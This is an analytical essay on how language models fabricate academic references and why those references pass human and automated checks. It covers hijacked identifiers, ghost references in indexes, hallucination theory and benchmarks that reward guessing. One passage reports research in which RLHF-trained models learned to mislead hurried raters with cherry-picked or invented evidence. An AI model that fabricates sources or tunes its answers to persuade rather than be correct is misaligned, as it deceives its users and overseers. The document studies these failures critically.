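In this case, the references fit the subject, and the authors fit the titles. CIDRAP's account doesn't cover whether each reference also suited the sentence that cited it. That would be harder to establish, because someone would have to read each sentence and judge what kind of evidence it needed.

Real references in a paper like this would also mostly be about the same operation and by urologists. If nearly all the references fit the subject, real and invented alike, a reader learns almost nothing about whether one is real from seeing that it fits, and only a misfit would be informative. An overly exact fit may sometimes be suspicious, but a paper on a narrow subject has good reason to cite narrow work.

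### Are specialists better protected?

A specialist can notice more mismatched details than a newcomer. Somebody outside medicine would probably accept a cardiologist's name on a paper about joining ureters to the intestine, while a urologist might question it. But a well-chosen detail may also convince a specialist more, because it matches what they expect. A newcomer has few such expectations and may find a well-chosen detail no more convincing than a poorly chosen one.

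Specialists can still recognise a fabrication that suits its subject, because they remember some of the actual literature. This is easiest for the person falsely named as the author. Book and Film Globe's *These Aren’t the Books You’re Looking For* reports that when the reading list credited the novelist Min Jin Lee with *Nightshade Market*, she could say at once that she had written no such book. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a pharmacology journal's article criticising websites where readers point out flaws in published papers. The article cited a paper that Ivan Oransky never wrote. Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a site that covers errors and misconduct in science, so he is a natural person to cite on that subject, and almost any other reader would find his name reassuring.

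Other specialists remember much less than the author does, and nobody can remember every paper in a field. Topaz, who had been studying AI for 15 years, told CBS News that an AI tool once put an invented citation into one of his own papers (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). The citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. This is one anecdote, and the reviewers may never have looked at that reference.

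Tversky and Kahneman's work with doctors is firmer evidence that expertise doesn't stop people from relying on fit. They gave 103 hospital doctors short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One case was a woman with a blood clot in the lung, for which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very untypical. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of answers ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical symptom alone. The wording is unlikely to explain this error, because 60 of the 62 doctors asked about it said they had taken each symptom to be one among others, not the only one.

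Training in statistics did help in one version of the Linda problem. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements on a scale, only 36% committed the fallacy. So knowing the relevant rule may protect people more than knowing the subject. Neither experiment involved references, though, and a doctor who misjudges a combination of symptoms might still recognise a made-up paper.

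The nearest thing to a direct test with specialists is now mainly of historical interest. Abani, Volk and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, recruited 13 certified specialists in that field. They chose three published papers and had the ChatGPT of May 2023 write a rival abstract, introduction and reference list for each. The specialists saw the human and AI versions side by side, without the internet or any books, and had to say which one a machine had written. They could also answer that they were unsure. They judged the abstracts first and then reconsidered with the introductions and references:

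| Subject | Familiarity | Correct from abstract alone | Correct with introduction and references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs that detect the Covid virus by scent | Low | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Markers of an inflammatory disease in dogs | High | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Staining of a cannabinoid receptor | Moderate | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

Abani and colleagues conclude that specialists do better on subjects they know well. The results fit that conclusion, but the difference was three people with the abstracts alone and one once the rest of the text was available. With only one paper at each level of familiarity, the difference could also have arisen because some abstracts were easier than others.

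The reviewers' comments are more useful than the scores. One specialist objected that the AI version on the inflammatory disease opened by stressing severe neurological effects, which are rare and which a neurologist would be unlikely to begin with. A newcomer could hardly have noticed this. A reviewer of the texts on the cannabinoid receptor picked out the AI version only because its references had generic author names such as Davis, Johnson and Smith, and found the references hard to assess because the topic was outside their own research.

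The study tested whether specialists could recognise AI authorship, which is a different task from recognising falsehood because both people and machines can write true or false abstracts. Some of the reviewers' reasons, such as better English in the AI version, do not indicate whether the content is true. ChatGPT also supplied its references only after the researchers asked for 15 fictitious ones, and a model that presents its references as real may choose more convincing names. In the urology paper, the invented references all listed real urologists as authors, so checking for common surnames such as Davis, Johnson and Smith would not have helped identify them.

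## Fabrications with real parts, and checks that seem to confirm them

Real names, like those in the urology paper, suit the topic and have the right format, so a real part can make a fabrication more plausible both semantically and structurally.

Page ranges, volume numbers and identifiers look wrong only when they break a format rule, so they need only structural plausibility. Titles and authors depend more on semantic plausibility, because they mostly look wrong when they don't fit the subject. A reader can judge whether a title suits an article about power grids, but not whether page 3627 does. When a reference has both kinds of plausibility, no single field looks wrong, and the remaining fault is that the fields don't belong together.

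Morley, whose employer sells citation-checking software, gives an example of a fabricated reference in *The fake citation landscape*. It credits "Holder, T., et al." with "Momentum-space topology in materials", in volume 12 of *Nature Communications*, 2021. The journal never published this paper, but a Tobias Holder has published there on related topics, and its 2021 volume is volume 12. A specialist could therefore compare the author with the topic, the topic with the journal and the volume with the year, and find nothing wrong.

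### Ansari's five categories

Ansari sorted the 100 references on GPTZero's NeurIPS list, which came from 53 papers, into five categories. He chose each reference's primary category by the fault that a reviewer trying to verify it would find most obvious:

| Category | Count | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | No overlap with any real work | "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", supposedly from a 2023 conference |
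| Partial corruption | 27 | Real and invented details together | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", credited to nine people who did publish together that year, under another title |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A valid identifier that belongs to a different paper | The few-shot learning reference with arXiv:2107.13586 |
| Placeholder | 2 | Template text that nobody filled in | "Firstname Lastname and Others", with "URL or arXiv ID to be updated" |
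| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A suitable title that no paper has | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2" |

These categories overlap, since a total fabrication usually has a suitable title too, so Ansari also gave each reference a secondary category. This was semantic hallucination for 63 references and identifier hijacking for 29, and the other eight were spread over the remaining categories. The most common pairing, total fabrication plus semantic hallucination, applied to 50 references. One of these is "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting", by J. Smith and A. Patel, in an *International Journal of Financial Technology* that doesn't exist.

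He argues that each layer passes a quick check that a hurried reviewer might make. A suitable title sounds right for the area, a valid identifier gives a working link, and a well-known researcher or conference is familiar to the reviewer. In his view, a reference that passes such checks will get through unless somebody confirms that all its fields belong to the same work.

### What the coding can show

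The three checks are sensible guesses about what reviewers do, and a reference with a suitable title, a working link and a familiar name would probably pass them. But the data can't show that this is why the references got through, because all 100 were in accepted papers and Ansari had no fabrications that reviewers caught to compare them with. If the caught fabrications had just as many layers, the layers wouldn't explain why the others got through. The published placeholders also suggest that some reviewers didn't check the references at all.

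Ansari reports as a critical finding that 100% of the references were "compound", meaning that they combined two kinds of fault. His method produced this result, because he assigned every reference a secondary category. The second category often adds little. When a total fabrication is also labeled a semantic hallucination, the extra label means only that its title suits the field, which is also true of most real references.

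The counts of 63 and 29 are also hard to interpret because each reference could have only one secondary category. A reference coded for its hijacked identifier couldn't also be coded for its suitable title, so the true number of suitable titles is probably well above 63.

Ansari did all the coding himself over three days, so there is no way to tell how often a second coder would have chosen the same categories. He also describes the "Mineclip" reference as both a total fabrication and a case of hijacking, although his definitions require an invented identifier for the first and a valid one for the second. The researchers who cited it later supplied the correct reference, a real paper with the same first author, so "no overlap with any real work" also seems wrong as a description of it.

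The notes that Shmatko and colleagues published with each reference allow a rough check of Ansari's totals. According to the notes, 13 entries have an arXiv number that leads to a different paper, and five more have journal details that belong to an unrelated article. That makes 18 cases of a valid locator on the wrong item, but Ansari's primary and secondary codes for hijacking add up to 33. The notes also record some resemblance to a real work's title or authors in 43 entries, which leaves 57 without one, fewer than the 66 that Ansari classes as total fabrications. Neither of his totals looks firm, though he may have found things that aren't in the notes, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a resemblance.

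His wording also goes further than his evidence. He writes of "deception strategies" and of fabrications that anticipate how people verify references, although he grants that the models may not intend to deceive. A model that had learned only what references in a field usually look like would also produce suitable titles and familiar names, so we can't tell from the finished references alone whether a strategy was involved.

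### Mostly invented or mostly garbled?

Ansari concludes that language models "default to invention, not corruption". Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, concludes nearly the opposite from a much larger set of citations. Naser asked ten commercial models for papers on topics in four academic fields and searched three databases for each paper they gave. The best match received a score out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser treated a citation as confirmed at 80 or above and sorted the rest by score:

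| Best score | Naser's label | Share of unconfirmed citations |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss (a corrupted real title) | 31% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera (loosely inspired by real work) | 4.7% |
| Under 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each of them counted. Naser's largest group, "probable real", consists mostly of real papers. A language model with web search checked a sample of 75 and classified 71 as real. GPTZero's list could include very few such cases, because its software flagged only references it couldn't find online, and its definition excluded spelling mistakes and other errors that a person might plausibly make. Of Naser's citations outside the "probable real" group, about 74% are near misses, 11% are distant chimeras and 14% are fabrications.

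The samples also differ. Ansari's references come from finished papers at one AI conference, whose authors had a chance to correct them. Naser's come straight from small and mid-sized models working without search. Many of the prompts were for the most important papers on a topic, and a model is more likely to reproduce part of a famous paper's citation than part of an obscure one's. The mix also depends on the model. Distant chimeras made up 37% of the unconfirmed citations from GPT-5-mini and 29% of those from GPT-5-nano, but only 1–3% for nearly every other model.

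The scoring rule matters at least as much. GPTZero's list includes a reference to a real 2023 paper, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", with entirely invented authors. Naser's rule would give the reference 60 points for the title and 20 for the year, which is enough to confirm it as real.

An invented title can easily get a score similar to that of a corrupted real one. Suppose a database contains "Deep learning methods for crack detection in concrete bridges", and a model makes up "Deep learning approaches to crack detection in steel bridges". The titles share six of their 12 distinct words, which gives 30 points. If the year also matches, the total is 50 and the citation counts as a near miss, even with no author in common. The model may have partly reproduced the concrete paper's title, or it may have written a natural title for the subject.

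Scores under 30 are hard to get. If the year matches, two ten-word titles score under 30 only if they share at most two words. Few titles on a well-studied topic would differ that much from every title in three large databases, so the 6.0% reflects the threshold more than how often models invent papers.

Recognisable pieces of real work seem to be common in fabrications, since the notes on GPTZero's list mention them in 43 of 100 cases even after the filtering. The share invented from scratch depends on how that category is defined. Neither study can show how a model arrived at a particular reference.

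### Working links to the wrong paper

Identifier hijacking means attaching a valid identifier to the wrong item. It need not be deliberate, since a guess can produce a valid identifier. An invented arXiv number, for example, usually matches a real paper because arXiv numbers its papers in sequence.

GPTZero's list fits this well. It has 16 references with a complete arXiv number. Thirteen of the numbers open a different paper, and the other three appear to belong to the real paper that the reference garbles. The notes contain no report of a complete number that opens nothing. The list also has five DOIs, four of them marked in the notes as fake or non-existent. Invented DOIs usually fail because few of the possible codes are in use.

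Ansari rates hijacking as "very hard" to detect, which seems too pessimistic. The reference in Park and Cho's paper gives the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" and links to arXiv:2107.13586, but the paper on that page has a different title. The link misleads only readers who check that it works without comparing the titles.

Software is more likely to stop there than a person is. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, test whether web addresses work and claim that doing so would catch all five of Ansari's categories. But this check would miss hijacked identifiers, whose links work, and any reference without a link.

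Whether a DOI works isn't enough to show whether a reference is real or fake. Morley gives two published examples. One is a reference to an article on thyroid nodules that doesn't seem to exist, with a DOI that leads to a different article. The other is a reference to a real trial on tooth bleaching, with an invalid DOI. Morley notes that broken DOIs can also come from typing errors, software that misreads a reference, and journals changing hands.

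The same problem affects other registers. Rao and colleagues recount an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023) in which ChatGPT gave five medical references with non-existent titles. The ID numbers it gave for PubMed, the main index of medical research, belonged to unrelated papers. Finding an invented package name in a software registry is riskier still, because an attacker may have registered it to catch people who install packages that AI models make up, a practice called slopsquatting.

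### Records and pages that repeat a fabrication

Searching for the title avoids the problem of hijacked identifiers, but it can still seem to confirm a fabricated reference. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) explains how this happens in Google Scholar. He uses "ghost reference" to mean a citation to a work that doesn't exist.

Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to documents. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the bibliography alone and label it "CITATION". Such an entry has a title and a citation count, but no abstract. This is useful because many real works exist only in print or on sites that Google can't index. Tay's own blog posts have such entries. But an invented work can also get an entry if several papers cite it, and anyone who searches for its title will then find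 it listed with a citation count.

Some publishing platforms automatically link each reference to the reader's library, so clicking on a ghost reference can open what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy. Tay says that two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references that match a work they hold. This makes them safer for checking whether a work exists, but their software can still attach a ghost reference to a real paper with a similar title if the matching is too loose.

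Ordinary web pages can also seem to confirm a fabricated reference. Tay's main example is a non-existent work that was attributed to two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, and had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, the chatbot replied that the work existed and gave as its source a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

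A web page that cites a paper is decent evidence that the paper exists if the page's author has seen the paper. It is almost no evidence if the author copied the reference from elsewhere or got it from a chatbot, and ten such pages may be no better than one. This is true of any claim that people repeat online, including claims about court cases and quotations, so it probably applies to other fabrications better than the evidence about identifiers does.

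### Ghost references before language models

Tay argues that people produced ghost references long before chatbots by misremembering a paper, merging two papers into one, or copying a faulty reference without checking it. He cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Most of the others probably copied the reference from another bibliography, so one person's mistake could spread to many papers.

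His main example supports this less well than he thought. He noticed that Google Scholar dated some of the citing papers to 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A reader who checked 41 of the citing works replied that all were from 2024 or later, except one dated 31 December 2023. The paper listed under 2021 seems to have been submitted in 2025.

The reader also found at least 30 different versions of the reference, including nine non-existent Routledge books with different subtitles and years, and four encyclopedia entries with invented DOIs. People who copy from each other mostly reproduce the same details, so this much variety looks more like models separately inventing similar works.

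A better-known case still supports the general claim that a reference matching no real work is not proof that someone used a language model. The publisher Elsevier made up a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article" to show authors how to format a reference. The management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing reported that hundreds of papers had cited it by 2017, apparently because their authors had left the sample in place.

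### Inherited errors

A model might also learn a ghost reference from a paper in its training data and repeat it. Ansari calls this "contamination inheritance" and thinks he has found a case. The reference credits Z. Zhu and five others with "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", supposedly from a 2022 computer vision conference. He found the same reference in the first version of "NFL-BA: Improving endoscopic SLAM with near-field light bundle adjustment" (arXiv:2412.13176), though later versions corrected it. He suggests that a model learned the reference from this paper and reproduced it for a NeurIPS author.

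A simpler explanation is that the authors carried the reference over from their own draft. On GPTZero's list, the NeurIPS paper that contains the reference is "NFL-BA: Near-Field Light Bundle Adjustment for SLAM in Dynamic Lighting". It shares an unusual abbreviation and a method with the arXiv paper, which is very probably an earlier version of it. Ansari also dates the arXiv paper to 2022, but its number begins with 2412, which means December 2024.

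The case still shows an error passing from one document to the next, but it isn't evidence that a model learned the error from its training data. Tay doubts that models learn ghost references this way, because any one of them makes up a tiny fraction of that data. He knows of no study that has tested the idea. Researchers could test it by measuring how often models reproduce ghost references from before 2020.

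### Invented addresses from systems that search

A model with web search could in principle cite only pages it has found. Rao and colleagues tested whether this happens, using about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. Two were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and the other eight were ordinary chatbot models with search. All ten date from 2025 or earlier.

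The researchers requested each page. If an address returned an error, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none. These are some of the results:

| System | Not working | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
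| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that the deep research agents invented addresses more often than the search models, 10.7% against 4.8% overall. The gap comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than most of the search models, and two agents are too few to support a general conclusion about deep research agents.

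A model that cites a stale address, one whose page is now dead, must have got that address from somewhere. GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models cited no stale addresses, which suggests that they made up the addresses that failed. This evidence is weak at best, because there were only 300 to 400 addresses from each of these models.

The researchers call their hallucination rates lower bounds, which is doubtful because the Wayback Machine lacks copies of many real pages. If one of those pages has since disappeared, it would count as hallucinated. Other errors make the rates too low, since an invented address that happens to open a real page counts as working.

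A model that can search can still invent a web address if it writes out the address itself. Tay describes a safer design for tools that search a fixed collection of papers. Each retrieved passage comes with a code, and the model cites only the code. An ordinary program then checks that the code exists and inserts the stored reference, so the model never writes an author or a title. A system that searches the open web can't easily do this, because it has no fixed collection of reliable records.

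Such a system can still check its addresses afterwards. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because the sites blocked automated visits. It tests only whether a page opens, so it would accept a working link to the wrong paper.

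## Why models get form and topic right and the facts wrong

The same formats and topic associations recur in millions of training documents, so a language model has many chances to learn that a surname comes before the initials, or that papers about bumblebees appear in ecology journals. But no rule determines the page on which a particular article starts, and that page number may appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like this arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning the rules of arithmetic.

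### One citation, field by field

Suppose someone asks a model without web search for a study of how city heat affects bumblebees, and the model has never seen one. It might produce this reference, invented for illustration:

> Chen, L. et al. Urban heat reduces foraging in bumblebees. *Scientific Reports* 9, 14872 (2019).

At each step, the model gives every possible continuation a probability and usually picks one of the likelier ones:

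| What it writes | What makes this likely | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, L. et al. | References start with a surname, and Chen is a common one in science | Thousands of other surnames |
| Urban heat reduces foraging in bumblebees | The request supplies the topic, and ecology titles often state a result | Many other titles |
| *Scientific Reports* | It publishes a great many papers, including ecology | Dozens of other journals |
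| 9 | The journal's volumes have low numbers | The other volumes |
| 14872 | An article number comes next | Thousands of other numbers |
| (2019) | Volume 9 came out in 2019 | Nothing |

When a model reaches the article number in a reference, it can be almost certain to write a number even though no particular number is likely. If it spreads its probability evenly over 20,000 numbers, the chance that it writes a well-formed number is close to 100%, but each particular number has a 0.005% chance. But thousands of reference lists give the same starting page for a famous paper like LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's "Deep learning", so a model that has written the rest of that reference should put nearly all its probability on 436. The reader sees a number in both cases and can't tell how much probability the model gave it.

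The model is also unlikely to stop halfway through a made-up citation. Kalai and Vempala note that text rarely contains retractions such as "actually never mind, I have no idea", so a model trained to predict text will rarely write one. Once it has written an author and a title, a journal is by far the most likely thing to come next.

If models learn facts through repetition, they should do worse on recent papers, which fewer documents mention. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and all ten gave a higher share of unconfirmed citations when asked for recent ones. The gap ranged from 12 to 24 percentage points. Naser's average rates for the two kinds of request are hard to reconcile with the totals for each model, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

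### Producing a valid answer and recognising one

Even a system that produced the whole reference at once would not have the article number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this point precise in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by comparing the task of producing valid statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid.

They turn the model into a judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but false statements. The judge then takes a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

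error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Here, δ is the gap between how often the accepted statements occur in the training distribution and how often the model produces them.

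With birthdays, for example, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model always gives the right birthday for 80% of the people in the questions and, for everyone else, gives each date a probability of 1/365. The judge's threshold is 1/364, so it accepts the right dates for the first group and rejects every date for the second. It therefore rejects 20% of the true statements and accepts none of the false ones. True statements make up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0), so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

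Calibration matters because pretraining pushes models towards it. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so training should remove most of the discrepancy.

### Facts that appear once

To use this result, we need to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. I. J. Good published a way to do this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 50 of them are each the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 50/1,000, or 5%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of a person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training data.

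Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts in this case. They use the once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, so the bound would hold even if a model memorised every once-seen fact.

The full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

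Here s is the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact, w is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20%, w = 364, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the minimum hallucination rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8% and the minimum falls to 7.7%, so "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. For the larger dataset, some calibrated model hallucinates at most 20.1% of the time.

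### What the theory assumes and what it leaves out

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Relaxing these assumptions would probably lead to more hallucinations, so they don't weaken the argument much. The assumption that the model is calibrated is more important, because a model can avoid errors if it doesn't have to be calibrated.

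A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI also describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and declines to answer anything else. Neither system hallucinates, but neither matches the distribution of ordinary text. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. The "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title therefore applies only to calibrated models.

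In a controlled test described in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns made a model less calibrated by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less.

A bigger problem is that the bound may hardly apply to invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that publishing is meant to advertise work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. If few references appear only once, s is close to zero and the bound predicts almost nothing. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause invented references.

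Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault in these cases because a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database does. This seems right but incomplete. A paper can appear several times in the training data and still be stored too weakly for the model to reproduce its full citation. But many requests also have no correct answer. Someone who asks for five papers showing a particular result may be asking for more than exist, and better memory would help only if the model then gave fewer than five.

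The theory also assumes correct form, because its basic version covers only plausible statements. Kalai and colleagues explain separately that models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns a good model can learn. Together, the two explanations account for references with good form and wrong facts, but only the explanation of factual errors includes a numerical bound.

### Tests that reward guessing

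After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and make fewer false claims. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through this stage because the field's main tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average. With a three-point deduction, guessing would raise the expected score only if the model were more than 75% sure.

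"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of the ten influential tests it reviews give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, despite making more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

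In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and then declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. These percentages follow from their published scores, with rounding errors of a point or so:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Declined with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
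| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by between a third and two thirds, but it also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model knows what a wrong answer costs. When they did this, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

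But stating the rule alone didn't make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful safeguard. The explanation also depends on developers leaving such safeguards out for that reason, which the experiment doesn't show. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that developers don't always do this, since OpenAI released it even though it declines to answer most SimpleQA questions and scores below o4-mini on accuracy.

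A request for references creates a similar incentive, because a list of five looks more helpful than a list of two. In Naser's audit, the ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. The request seems to give the model an occasion to invent something, but the gap in its knowledge was already there, so Naser's conclusion that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic" seems only partly right. The result also doesn't show whether the prose of those answers contained false statements.

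### Familiar names

Some models carry internal signals of whether they can recall facts about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate signals. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

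One signal responded to known names of all four kinds, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown and song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers then changed the strength of these signals to see whether they affected the answers. Boosting the unknown-name signal in the smaller Gemma model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing this signal made refusals much rarer.

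Boosting the known-name signal had a weaker effect overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but smaller in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but signals that a name is familiar suppress that default. This works well when the model can also recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Karpathy's name was familiar enough for the model to answer, although it apparently couldn't recall a paper he had written.

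By this report's definition, that answer is a mistake about a real paper, not a fabrication. The same failure could plausibly produce an invented title, since a model can recognise an author's name without having learned the titles of the author's papers. It is less clear whether this failure explains references like those in the urology paper, because the model probably generated the surgeons' names itself rather than getting them from the user.

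A later study suggests that a model can contain a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten small and mid-sized open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each model began its answer, they measured the difference between its strongest tendency to start answering and its strongest tendency to start declining. This difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

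Nguyen and colleagues found that a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined, determines whether it answers or declines. Components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour declining act later and often fail to reverse the decision to answer. Weakness can't be the only reason they fail, because the models still attempted about as many unanswerable questions when the researchers amplified the declining components by up to 1,000 times. Many of these questions had no definite answer or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, so they differ from a request for a reference that was in the training data but that the model can't reproduce.

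### When people reward what convinces them

Developers often train models on human ratings, which reward whatever the raters believe is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects wrong answers. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some answers about the passages defended a wrong conclusion with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

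The models were small by current standards and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The result still shows how training could unintentionally make fabrications more convincing. A hurried rater will think better of an answer if it cites an invented source that fits its claim, unless the rater looks up the source.

One response has been to reward correct answers instead of convincing ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that, for short factual questions, gave one point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and none for a wrong answer. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the model then declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about 27%. Overall accuracy also fell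 slightly, so the new model would score lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

### How often recent models still get facts wrong

The clearest results for leading models in early 2026 come from SimpleQA, where the models, apparently without web search, got between 28% and 47% of their answers wrong. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so these error rates are much higher than users would see on everyday questions. Most of the errors are wrong dates or names, not invented papers.

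Models differ greatly in what they do when they don't have the right answer. In those results, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a wrong answer to about 48% of the questions it failed to get right and declined the rest, while Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to about 97%. The website Live in the Future reports a similar measure for slightly newer models on another recall test, AA-Omniscience: 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5. The website is a secondary source, and the two tests use different questions, so small differences between their results mean little. These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the model's answers are false.

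Naser's audit of references covers more models than most, though none is a leading model of late 2026. Without search, the share of citations that Naser couldn't confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and also varied by academic field. These figures overstate fabrication, because most of the unconfirmed citations were ones Naser calls "probable real". Excluding those leaves about 17.4% of all citations unconfirmed. A model with web search checked 75 of these and found that eight were real, which lowers the estimate to about 15.5%.

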